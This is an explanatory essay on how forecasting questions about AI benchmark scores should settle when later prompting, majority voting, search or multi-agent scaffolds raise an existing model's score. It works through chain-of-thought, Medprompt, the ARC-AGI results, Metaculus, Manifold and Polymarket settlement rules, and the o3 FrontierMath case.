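# Resolving benchmark forecasts when new prompting methods later raise an old model's score

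## What a benchmark forecast is settled on

A benchmark forecast is a prediction about how well an AI system will do on a standard test. Benchmark scores are among the few public measurements of AI progress that appear regularly, and people can check forecasts against them. But months after a company releases a model and announces its score, somebody may get a higher score from the same model by prompting it better or letting it try each problem many times. The forecast can then be checked against either score, and which one counts depends on what the question writer specified in advance.

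### Benchmarks, platforms and resolution criteria

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a way of grading the answers, and the score is usually the share of tasks a model gets right. MATH, for example, has maths-contest problems with free-form answers, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. Software usually does the grading, so a whole test can run without a person reading any of the answers. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency, consistent ways of running such tests are only starting to appear.

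A forecasting platform is a website that collects predictions about future events, combines them into one forecast and records who does well. On Metaculus, members enter probabilities directly and the site publishes their median, with more weight on recent forecasts. On Manifold, members use play money to buy shares in an outcome. Each correct share pays one unit at the end, so the price of a share works as a probability. Hypermind also uses play money, though its best traders split cash prizes of a few thousand euros a year. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, counted 1,141 resolved markets there since May 2014.

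The grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2023) reviewed 111 questions on AI progress that it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, with a parallel run on Hypermind. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously; some of the others had horizons of more than six years.

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide how a question resolves. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract. Only its administrators can resolve a question, and they follow the text wherever a reasonable reading allows, because if two careful readers understand a question differently, one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. On Manifold, the person who created the market resolves it and may use their own judgement, and moderators overturn the result only in exceptional cases.

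Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear. It annuls a question when the facts are clear but the wording does not cover them, or when an assumption behind the question no longer holds. Nobody receives a score in either case. One such assumption is that a data source will keep the same method, which is risky for benchmarks because their maintainers revise them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%, even though staff vet the questions first.

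Metaculus asks question writers to consider whether they want to forecast a particular source or the "true answer". For a benchmark question, the source is a leaderboard or paper, and the true answer is what the model can do when used well. Much of the trouble with settling benchmark questions comes from wording that leaves this choice open.

### What a score belongs to

It is natural to talk of a model's score as if it were like the weight of a stone. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, a single-author preprint that audits the public record up to 12 August 2026, treats it instead as one observation, which depends on the test and the conditions as much as on the model:

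$$Y = h_{b,v}(\theta_{m,t};\, p, r, j) + \varepsilon$$

Here *Y* is the score that somebody observes. The seven small letters record where it came from, and Costa's full notation attaches all of them to *Y* as subscripts:

- *m* is the model.
- *b* is the benchmark family and *v* its version.
- *p* is the protocol: the prompt, any worked examples, the tools, and the software around the model that feeds it prompts and selects answers (the scaffold, or harness).
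- *r* is the inference budget, meaning the resources the model may spend while answering, such as tokens or repeated attempts.
- *j* is the judge or scoring procedure.
- *t* is the date of the observation.

Here θ is the model's underlying ability, which nobody observes directly and which may have several dimensions. The function *h* turns that ability into an expected score under the given conditions, and ε is the remaining error. Costa does not estimate any of this from data. The equation lists the factors behind a score, which shows how many things a bare percentage leaves out.

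Even if the model does not change, so that θ stays fixed, the score can change with any of the other variables, including the version of the test. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, revised its test from version 1.0 to 1.1. For the seven systems with results on both, Costa found a slope of 1.206 between the two sets of results on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390. A slope of one would mean that the revision multiplied every result by the same factor. At 1.206, if one system's old result was twice another's, its new result tends to be about 2.3 times the other's. Seven systems is a small sample, but it is enough to make "the score on METR's test" too ambiguous for a contract. The judge can also affect the score, and Costa cites work in which the same answers received different scores after researchers replaced the language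 model that graded them. Even θ carries a date, because a developer may update a system without changing its name.

Forecast disputes mostly concern *p* and *r*. Choosing these well is called elicitation, which covers everything people do to get a model to show what it can do, from prompts and examples to repeated sampling, tools and surrounding software. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an evaluation network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends using the same grading criteria and graders for every model. Whether to fix prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators have reason to hold them constant for a like-for-like comparison, but to find out what a model is capable of, they have to look for the conditions that suit it, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

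Too little elicitation hides abilities that the model has, and too much tuning can overfit to the test and inflate the score. Limited and extensive elicitation both have legitimate uses, and they produce different scores for the same model on the same day. Even careful measurement cannot show a forecaster which score a question was about.

### When the model existed and when somebody showed the score

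Settlement rules often fail to distinguish the date a model was created from the date somebody demonstrated the score, and the gap between them can be long. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reviewed forecasts that Steinhardt had commissioned on MATH and MMLU. In a comment on the post, a forecaster said he had avoided the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

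Steinhardt's questions were settled on the public record, using the "highest credibly claimed benchmark accuracy by any ML system" as of 30 June 2023. That was 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from GPT-4. He remarked that several known techniques would probably have raised the MMLU score, but nobody had formally documented them on that benchmark, so they did not count. A paper from that August reported 84.3% on MATH for GPT-4 with a code interpreter. GPT-4 had been public since March, but the paper came out after the deadline.

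For questions about when something will happen, Metaculus's general policy is to use the date the criteria were met, even if the evidence becomes conclusive later. This leaves open which event the criteria describe. If they read "an AI system reaches 90%", the date could be the day the model was released, the day a team ran the test, or the day the team published the result.

### Three forms of question

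A frontier question is about the best score any system has achieved by a given date. For a hypothetical benchmark called TideBench, one such question would be "What will be the highest score by any AI system on TideBench as of 31 December 2027?" Steinhardt's questions have this form, as does Barnett's (2021) Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. It opened in December 2021 and settled at 0.948 in January 2025, compared with a community forecast of 0.95.

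A named-model question is about the score of one particular model, such as "What will Heron-2 score on TideBench?" A date question is about when any AI system first reaches a score threshold, such as "When will an AI system first score 90% on TideBench?"

Later elicitation can affect all of these questions, but it affects the named-model question most, because the model never changes and nearly all movement in its score after release comes from how people test it. In a frontier question, new models keep arriving, and a better prompt for an old model matters only if it lifts that model past the current leader before the deadline. The answer to a date question can change if a later discovery shows that the threshold was within reach earlier and the wording allows backdating. The Heron-2 question above has no single answer because it specifies neither a deadline nor a protocol.

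### Four settlement rules

Question writers have four main ways to pick the number.

- Under the release-time rule, the question settles on the score reported for the model when its developer announces it or first makes it available.
- Under the best-by-deadline rule, it settles on the highest admissible score that anyone publishes by a stated date, whatever method produced it.
- Under the capability-existed rule, it settles on whether some existing system could have reached the threshold, even if nobody had shown it.
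- Under the fixed-protocol rule, it settles on the score from a test procedure that stays the same for every model.

Suppose the question is whether Heron-2 will reach 75% on TideBench by 30 June. Its developer releases it in March and reports 71%. An independent tester, who gives every model the same prompt and one attempt, gets 68%. In September a university team samples 64 answers to each problem, submits the most common one, and publishes a score of 79%. The release-time, fixed-protocol and best-by-deadline rules all give No, though the best-by-deadline rule would have given Yes if the deadline had been in December. The capability-existed rule gives Yes if the resolver accepts the September result as evidence about a model that had been public since March.

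In Costa's notation, the release-time rule uses *Y* at the *p* and *r* the developer chose, while a fixed protocol specifies *p*, *r* and *j* in advance. The best-by-deadline rule uses the largest *Y* over all published settings. This maximum cannot be lower than the release score if that score is admissible, and a later deadline cannot reduce it. Luck also raises it, because the highest of many noisy results is partly due to ε. The capability-existed rule uses the largest *h* over all settings that anyone could have used, which nobody can look up. Metaculus normally rejects questions that would take its administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, and a question with this rule could easily take longer.

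### How platforms score a forecast

Once a question has settled, the platform compares the outcome with the probability that each forecaster gave. A proper scoring rule is one under which forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. The obvious method, awarding forecasters the probability they put on whatever happened, is not proper because it rewards misreporting. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of forecasting whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer of about 17% earns 0.72 on average under this method, while answering 5% earns 0.80.

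The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Write *p* for the probability of Yes (no longer the protocol), and let *o* be 1 if the question settles Yes and 0 if it settles No:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 on a Yes and 0.64 on a No. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of Yes is *q* and forecasts *p*. The expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*, so the rule is proper. Some reports add the squared errors for Yes and No, which doubles the score on a two-outcome question, as Servan-Schreiber points out. A Brier score of 0.25 from one site may therefore match 0.125 from another.

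The logarithmic score, on which Metaculus builds all its scores, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome:

$$L = o \ln p + (1 - o)\ln(1 - p)$$

With the logarithmic score, higher is better and zero is perfect. It is also proper, since the expected value *q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*) peaks at *p* = *q*. The two rules differ most for forecasters who are confident and wrong. If the answer is No, a forecast of 99% scores −4.6 and one of 99.9% scores −6.9, whereas their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998. Metaculus limits yes/no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep the losses finite. For numeric questions such as Barnett's, it uses the logarithm of the probability density that the forecaster placed on the result.

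Manifold needs no such formula, because traders' gains and losses depend on the price they pay. A trader who believes the chance is 60% and buys Yes at 50% expects to gain a tenth of a unit per share, and has an incentive to keep buying until the price reaches 60%.

All these incentives depend on the outcome as the criteria define it. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that Heron-2 could reach 75% with good prompting, and thinks that, if it could, there is an even chance that somebody will publish the result in time. The honest forecast is 45% under the best-by-deadline rule and 90% under the capability-existed rule, if the resolver finds out whether Heron-2 could reach that score.

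## How a released model's score rises without a new model

When training ends, the developer stops changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. Better elicitation can still raise the model's score substantially, and the simplest method is to ask it to show its reasoning.

### Writing out the working

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths word problems. Google's language model PaLM 540B got 17.9% of them right when the prompt began with eight example questions, each followed by only its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to the eight answers. The same model then wrote out its own working before answering and got 56.9%.

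A language model produces text piece by piece, and everything it has written becomes input for the next piece. Writing out the working therefore turns one hard problem into several easier ones. Wei and colleagues tested other explanations for the benefit. The score stayed about the same when the model wrote a row of dots before the answer, and when it put the working after the answer. The first result counts against the idea that the benefit comes simply from extra computation, and the second against the idea that working only helps the model retrieve relevant knowledge. Writing just an equation helped on one-step and two-step problems but did little on GSM8K, where the hard part is getting from the story to the equation.

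Kojima, Gu and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the worked examples were not necessary. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" and used a second prompt to extract the final number. This raised the GSM8K score of text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, from 10.4% to 40.7%, but brought no gain on commonsense questions. Later that year, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* used an automatic search for better wording and found a longer version of the sentence that raised the GSM8K score to 43.0%.

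Writing out the working does not help every model. PaLM 8B, a much smaller version of PaLM, dropped from 4.9% to 4.1% on GSM8K when it did so. The result also depends on who writes the prompt. Two of Wei's co-authors failed to write one that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third then wrote one with which the model did the task perfectly. Anyone who resolved a question after the first two attempts would have recorded that the model could not do the task.

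### Voting on the answer

Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, drew 40 chains of working for each problem and submitted the most common final answer. GSM8K accuracy rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B, and from 60.1% to 78.0% for OpenAI's code-davinci-002. Kojima and colleagues assembled the scores for PaLM 540B with and without worked examples:

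| What PaLM 540B does on GSM8K | No worked examples | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 12.5% | 17.9% |
| Writes working, then answers | 43.0% | 56.9% |
| Writes working many times, submits the most common answer | 70.1% | 74.4% |

The weights are the same in all six cells.

To see why voting helps, let π*ᵢ*(*a*) be the probability that the model gives answer *a* to problem *i*, and let *a*\**ᵢ* be the correct answer. With one sample per problem, the expected score is the average probability of the correct answer. With a very large number of independent samples, the score approaches the share of problems on which the correct answer is the model's single most likely one:

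$$A_1 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i(a_i^*), \qquad A_\infty = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i^* = \arg\max_a \pi_i(a)\big]$$

A model may be wrong most of the time and still reach the right answer by a vote over many samples, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. If it gives the correct answer 30% of the time and seven different wrong answers 10% of the time each, a large vote is almost always right. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is common in reasoning problems, because sound reasoning leads to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones. But if the correct answer comes up 30% of the time and a single wrong answer 45%, a large vote almost always picks the wrong one, and the model does worse than with a single sample.

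Voting never consults the answer key, so an ordinary user could do the same thing. The cost is 40 answers in place of one.

### Medprompt

Examples, working and votes can also be combined. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-4 on medical exam questions in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* and called the method Medprompt. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar questions in a separate training set and puts them in the prompt with working that GPT-4 wrote earlier. The software has already discarded any examples where GPT-4's final answer was wrong. GPT-4 then answers the test question five times, and the software uses the most common answer. The answer options are in a different order each time because GPT-4 tends to favour certain positions in the list.

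On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples and 90.2% with Medprompt. The written reasoning added 3.4 points, and the examples and the vote over shuffled answer choices added 2.2 points each. Nori and colleagues call these shares approximate because they depend on the order in which the parts were added.

The paper tested only selected subjects from MMLU. In anatomy, for instance, GPT-4's score rose from 80.0% to 89.6%. McKay reports in *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques to Push the Boundaries of Frontier AI* that Microsoft's researchers then modified the method and reached 90.10% on the whole benchmark. Steinhardt had found no such documented improvement when his MMLU question resolved at 86.4%, and this one came about half a year too late to count.

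### Searching with a checker

Voting fails when the correct answer is rare. If there is some way to recognise a correct answer, however, even a rare one is enough. Let *s* be the chance that one sample is correct. The chance that at least one of *k* independent samples is correct is

$$1 - (1 - s)^k$$

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, there is a more than 99.9% chance that 8,000 attempts will include a correct solution. The correct solution must then be picked out from the other attempts.

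Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used GPT-4o to score 50% on the public test set of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), Greenblatt had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs per puzzle, each an attempt at the rule. His software ran every program on the example pairs and used the results to choose which programs' answers to use for the new grid.

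The example pairs are only a partial check, since a program can reproduce them and still have the wrong rule. Greenblatt also spent about six days on the method, writing prompts with detailed step-by-step reasoning and finding better ways to represent the grids as text. He reports that these additions improved substantially on 8,000 plain samples. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, gives a score of 43% for his method with 2,048 programs per puzzle. It also observes that accuracy in a search with an external checker grows with the logarithm of the computation. Each doubling of the number of samples then adds roughly the same number of points, so the score depends on how much somebody is willing to spend.

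### Tools

A tool can raise a model's score by taking over a step that the model does unreliably. Wei and colleagues used a Python program to recalculate the equations in PaLM 540B's written reasoning, which raised its GSM8K score from 56.9% to 58.6%. The gain was small because arithmetic slips caused only a small share of the wrong answers. Of 50 wrong answers they read from another Google model, 54% contained major errors of understanding or coherence, which a calculator cannot fix.

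Tools help more when the model can write whole programs. *PAL* (2022) had the model express its reasoning as Python code, which the computer ran to get the answer. The program has to break the problem down. When the examples in the prompt used single-line expressions, the method did no better than asking for the answer directly. GPT-4's August 2023 result on MATH also came from letting it write and run code.

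### Multi-agent scaffolds

A scaffold can combine all of these methods. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes one that an independent researcher built alone for ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI. It collects up to 29 candidate answers to a puzzle: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the grids, some from a deliberately imprecise picture and some from generated code, since different representations lead to different ideas. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates and the reasoning behind them, and their combined ranking decides the two guesses that ARC-AGI-2 allows.

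The copies of GPT-5.2 judge the candidates because voting does badly when most of them agree on the same wrong rule, as they do on the hardest puzzles. In Land's run on the public puzzles, judging solved seven more test grids than a majority vote over the same candidates.

On puzzles that ARC Prize keeps off the internet, Land's system scored 72.9%. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at its highest reasoning setting, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. The system cost $38.99 per puzzle, against $1.90 for GPT-5.2, though failed requests and retries probably inflated Land's bill. Land submitted it on 15 December 2025, but the official result appeared on 3 February 2026, too late for a question that closed at the end of January. The paper's abstract could also mislead someone resolving a question, because it lists "Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%" among the standalone models, while the paper's table shows that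 this entry is a scaffold by a developer called Poetiq.

In Google's AI co-mathematician, a coordinating agent divides a problem into parallel lines of work, and other agents search the literature, write and run code, attempt proofs and review the results. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a tiling problem on which Gemini 3.1 Pro alone attempted a purely theoretical solution. The scaffolded system turned the core of the problem into a logic puzzle that a standard software library could solve. This took several steps of writing and testing code, which is difficult in a single call to the model.

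Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the co-mathematician on Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of 50 very hard problems of which two are public samples. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, and the developers never saw them. The co-mathematician solved 23 of the other 48, or 48%, compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scaffold doesn't account for all of that difference. Epoch normally limits how many tokens a model may use, while the co-mathematician had no such limit and could work for up to 48 hours on each problem. Its proof-writing agent could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate and more powerful system, so the 19% is not quite a baseline for the same set of models.

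### How much the gains are worth

Ten points on one benchmark may be harder to gain than ten points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, and apply the improvement. Then estimate *C*′, the amount of training computation that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score:

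$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Most of the surveyed improvements had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Having the model write out its working gave a gain above 9 on many benchmarks, but made each answer about ten times as expensive. Having a second model rate 100 candidate solutions gave a gain above 26 on a maths benchmark, at 200 times the running cost.

These figures are rough, and Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate. They ran no experiments and mostly calculated lower bounds from published results, by finding a larger unimproved model that the improved one had beaten. Some of their improvements also involve further training, which changes the weights, so not every entry shows an unchanged model scoring higher. A gain of 5 on a maths benchmark does not mean the model performs as if it had five times the training compute on everything else.

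Metaculus has a more recent estimate from its tournaments for forecasting bots. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with scaffolds beat the same models without scaffolds by 5 to 11 points per question, on a score that compares each forecaster with the others. Plain frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding equals around nine months of model progress. The full range of 5 to 11 points works out to roughly six to twelve months. The estimate is probably high for a typical scaffold, because it comes from the winners, whose results include some good luck. In the earlier tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots running on frontier models finished in the top five.

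Gains from prompting can also disappear when developers train the behaviour into the next model. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes extensive working by default, beat the GPT-4 models with Medprompt even without special prompting, and that worked examples lowered its score. Land similarly reports that models released after his submission had already narrowed the gap with his scaffold at a fraction of the cost. On a frontier question, adding the full value of today's scaffolds to a forecast of model progress would therefore overestimate the score, because part of next year's progress will come from models that no longer need them.

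### Rises that are not gains in capability

Some score increases come from problems with the test or with how results are counted. If a model's training data included the test questions, its score partly measures memory. This contamination also inflates the score at release, so by itself it does not explain a later rise in an unchanged model. But the rise can come from an updated model under the same name, a prompt that includes test questions, or a web tool that finds the published answers. Nori and colleagues guarded against tuning to the test by hiding 20% of each dataset until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3% on the hidden part and 90.6% on the rest, so the tuning had probably not overfitted. They also found no evidence that GPT-4 had memorised the questions, but they acknowledge that testing a model from the outside cannot rule this out. Memorisation was also a concern with Greenblatt's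 50%, because the public puzzles were online when OpenAI trained GPT-4o. That concern eased when his method led a later ranking on puzzles that were not public.

Using the answer key to select answers distorts scores more. Under PASS@k, a task counts as solved if any of *k* attempts matches the key. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 94% with ten attempts, by the formula given earlier for search. Greenblatt's software had to choose its answer using only the information in the puzzle, whereas PASS@k lets the grader choose. ARC-AGI-2 permits a mild version by allowing two guesses, but everyone gets two, including the people who supplied the human baseline. Selection can also happen at the level of a whole dataset. Nori and colleagues note that the published scores for Google's medical models come from trying several methods and reporting the best one for each dataset,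 while their own GPT-4 scores use one method throughout.

Finally, the maintainers may correct the benchmark. In June 2026, a month after the co-mathematician paper, Epoch AI published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in the top tier. Converting the co-mathematician's 23 out of 48 into a score on the new version requires knowing which problems it solved and which ones Epoch changed or removed.

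## Settling on the score reported at release

The release-time rule excludes every later gain from prompting, voting or scaffolding, so forecasts about Heron-2 settle at the 71% that its developer announced. Good criteria also cover, in advance, cases where a developer announces a model months before releasing it, reports several scores on one test, or leaves the test out.

### Which announcement counts

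Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question on MATH, also created the Manifold market *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy*. It was about GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts scored 74% after the benchmark's creators discounted the experts' clear mistakes. Barnett's resolution source was the "first credible public release or publication from OpenAI documenting the model's performance statistics", which excludes later papers and results from outside testers.

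The wording identified the model less clearly. A model qualified if OpenAI's staff consistently called it GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, if a credible source estimated that its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or if more than 70% of Barnett's Twitter followers considered it the successor to GPT-4. The market resolved Yes on 28 August 2025, after a trader pointed to GPT-5's performance. But OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 in February, according to the background to Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025), and that model met the first condition by name. It scored 71.4% on GPQA in OpenAI's launch table, so the market would have resolved No under a literal reading of the criteria.

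Disputes can also arise over which version of the benchmark counts. In Manifold's *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?*, the description took its 74% score for human experts from a larger "extended" set of questions. One objection to settling the market was that nobody had published a model's score on that set.

### Whose measurement

The developer usually publishes the first score, but a question writer can specify an independent source instead. Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, has contracts on a model's "debut" score on Arena, a website that rates models from people's votes between pairs of answers. Ratings change as votes accumulate, so Polymarket's *Claude Mythos* contract uses the coding score at noon Eastern time on the day after the model first appears. It resolved Yes for a score of at least 1530 and No for at least 1540. If the leaderboard is down at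 noon, Polymarket uses the next available score, and the contract resolves No if none appears by the end of the seventh day.

Another Polymarket contract concerned Gemini 3's score on FrontierMath by 31 January 2026. It relied on Epoch AI's leaderboard and excluded studies that the leaderboard did not list. It also allowed "a consensus of credible reporting" as a secondary source, which could have allowed the excluded studies to count.

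Some question writers run the test themselves. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be at least a tiny bit strategic* is based on a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever brings it to 30 or more wins. Moving the total to anywhere from 20 to 29 lets the opponent win on the next turn. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made this mistake in almost every game. The creator promised to play 20 games against GPT-5 as soon as access opened, picking moves at random and using a prompt that was already on the page, without clever prompting or hints about strategy.

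That left little to argue about in the prompt, but the threshold was unclear. The market would resolve Yes if GPT-5 "does not make unforced mistakes" of this kind "in 90% or more" of the games. A commenter pointed out that this could mean GPT-5 had to play at least 18 of the 20 games without a mistake, or only that it had to make mistakes in fewer than 18, so three clean games would be enough. The phrase "tiny bit strategic" in the title suggests the lenient reading.

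A similar promise led to the quick settlement of Manifold's *Will GPT-5 like to delve?*, about a word that earlier versions of ChatGPT overused. The test was to send GPT-5 the same published request ten times on default settings and count the responses containing "delve", with five enough for a Yes. GPT-5 became available on 7 August 2025, according to Metaculus' *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (2024), and the market resolved No the next day.

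Publishing a prompt in advance does not stop the test questions from appearing in the model's training data. Barnett avoided this in Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) solve more than 2* by using the first five problems published after the model's debut on Project Euler, a website of maths problems that people solve by writing programs. The model had up to three attempts and a total of three hours of computing per problem. The first public document describing such a test would settle the market.

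The drawback is that the problems do not exist on launch day, so somebody has to run the test afterwards. After GPT-5 came out, a trader reported that it had solved around half of the most recent problems on MathArena, a site that tests models on new maths problems. None of those problems counted because they were all older than GPT-5, and the market was still trading at 63%. Barnett had also reused his definition of the next major model, so a strict resolver would have needed a test of GPT-4.5 on problems from early 2025.

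### Which of several reported results

A single announcement can contain several scores for the same model on the same test. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported o1's scores on AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school maths students. The model averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% when the most common of 64 answers was used, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 answers. A question with a threshold of 80% could have resolved either way on the day of the announcement, depending on which score counted.

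The setting can also change which model is ahead. On GPQA Diamond, a harder part of GPQA, o1 beat its early version, o1-preview, by 77.3% to 73.3% with one sample per question. With a vote over 64 samples, o1-preview led by 78.3% to 78.0%.

Barnett's GPQA criteria allowed a score from "any method", which in practice means the highest figure in the announcement. To compare models under equal conditions, it would be better to specify one sample per question and decide what happens if the developer reports only a score from voting across several samples.

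### A model that is announced but not available

OpenAI presented o3's results in a livestream on 20 December 2024 without releasing the model. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, had guessed this beforehand because the livestream's title mentioned only "early evals". Outside safety researchers could apply for early access, starting with the smaller o3-mini. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January and the full o3 soon after, but o3 did not come out until April 2025. It therefore counts in a question about scores "reported by the end of 2024" but not in one about models "released by the end of 2024".

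Some contracts define release precisely. Polymarket's *Next xAI Model* requires that the general public can use the model, and a name that appears on the company's website by mistake does not count. Polymarket's *Claude Mythos released by…?* excludes closed betas. The creator of Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model* ruled out anonymous test models on Arena and previews such as the early version of GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure service. Metaculus had separate questions for the announcement and release of GPT-5. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023) covered the announcement, and both questions resolved to 7 August 2025.

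### Launch figures in questions about the best score

Questions about the best score by a deadline often resolve to a launch figure as well, because new records tend to appear in developers' announcements. For example, the Metaculus question by romeodean (2024), *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025?*, opened in March 2024 and resolved on 1 January 2025 at 87.7. Willison's notes on the livestream 12 days earlier list the same GPQA Diamond score for o3. A question about the best score by any system therefore settled on a model the public could not yet use. OpenAI later gave o3 83.3% on GPQA Diamond without tools, 4.4 points lower, in a chart comparing it with the gpt-oss models.

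The MATH question has a similar history. OpenAI reported a score of 94.8% for o1 on 12 September 2024, when users could try only o1-preview, which scored 85.5%. OpenAI released o1 in December, followed by an updated version for developers. The question settled at 94.8 even though OpenAI (2024) reported 96.4% for the updated version on 17 December, two weeks before the deadline.

The difference mattered little to people who forecast a number. The median forecast on Barnett's question was 95.05%, which is 0.25 points above the official result of 94.8% and 1.35 points below 96.4%. Both scores fall within the middle half of the community's forecast, which ran from 92.87% to 97.15%. But a yes/no question with a threshold of 95% would have resolved in opposite ways under the two scores.

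### o3 on FrontierMath

So far, later work on a model has mostly raised its score. The best-known exception is o3's score on FrontierMath. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems (The Decoder). Epoch AI then tested the o3 that OpenAI released in April and published its results on 18 April (Crouse, 2025), with a score of around 10% (Gülen, 2025).

Epoch suggested several possible reasons. OpenAI might have used a stronger internal scaffold or more computation, and the two tests used different sets of problems. OpenAI's had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290, according to the report BusinessGhana carried. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said the public o3 was also a different model and that every released version used less computing power. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the public version for speed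 and practical use.

In Costa's notation, the model *m*, the benchmark version *v*, the protocol *p* and the budget *r* may all have differed between the two tests. We therefore cannot tell from the 15-point gap how much any one of them contributed, or conclude that OpenAI's figure was wrong for the system it tested. Another reason for caution was that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned and has the solutions to all but a holdout set.

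A question on whether o3 would score at least 20% on FrontierMath would have resolved Yes on the announcement and No on Epoch's test of the released model. Both results are defensible readings of "the score at release". Forecasters largely worked with the December figure. The background to Manifold's *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* gives 25.2% as the existing record. AI Digest's survey on progress in 2025 gave 2% as the starting point and 24% as the updated figure after o3. The median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and Epoch AI's review of the survey found that the result was 40.7%. The December figure was a poor guide to the released o3's performance, but the survey's respondents still forecast the frontier accurately.

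### Arguments for and against the rule

The main advantage of settling at release is speed, since forecasters can be scored within days of a launch. Later discoveries also cannot reopen the question. The evidence is usually a public document, so the resolver does not have to decide whether an elaborate scaffold was fair. Forecasters also have less to predict, because they need to estimate how good the model will be and how its developer will test it, but not how much effort others will later put into prompting it.

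A drawback is that the developer chooses the elicitation, and a company launching a product has a commercial reason to make its scores look good. OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum computation setting unless it stated otherwise. A developer can also leave a benchmark out. Many forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected companies to avoid reporting progress on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, because high scores could attract scrutiny. That may be one reason their median forecast was 62% when the result was 82%. Their worry was exaggerated in that case, but criteria that rely on a developer's announcement still need a fallback for a missing score.

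Results from outside testers can also be incomplete. The survey also covered RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, and settled it at 1.13 using Gemini 3 Pro's results on five of them. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if tested.

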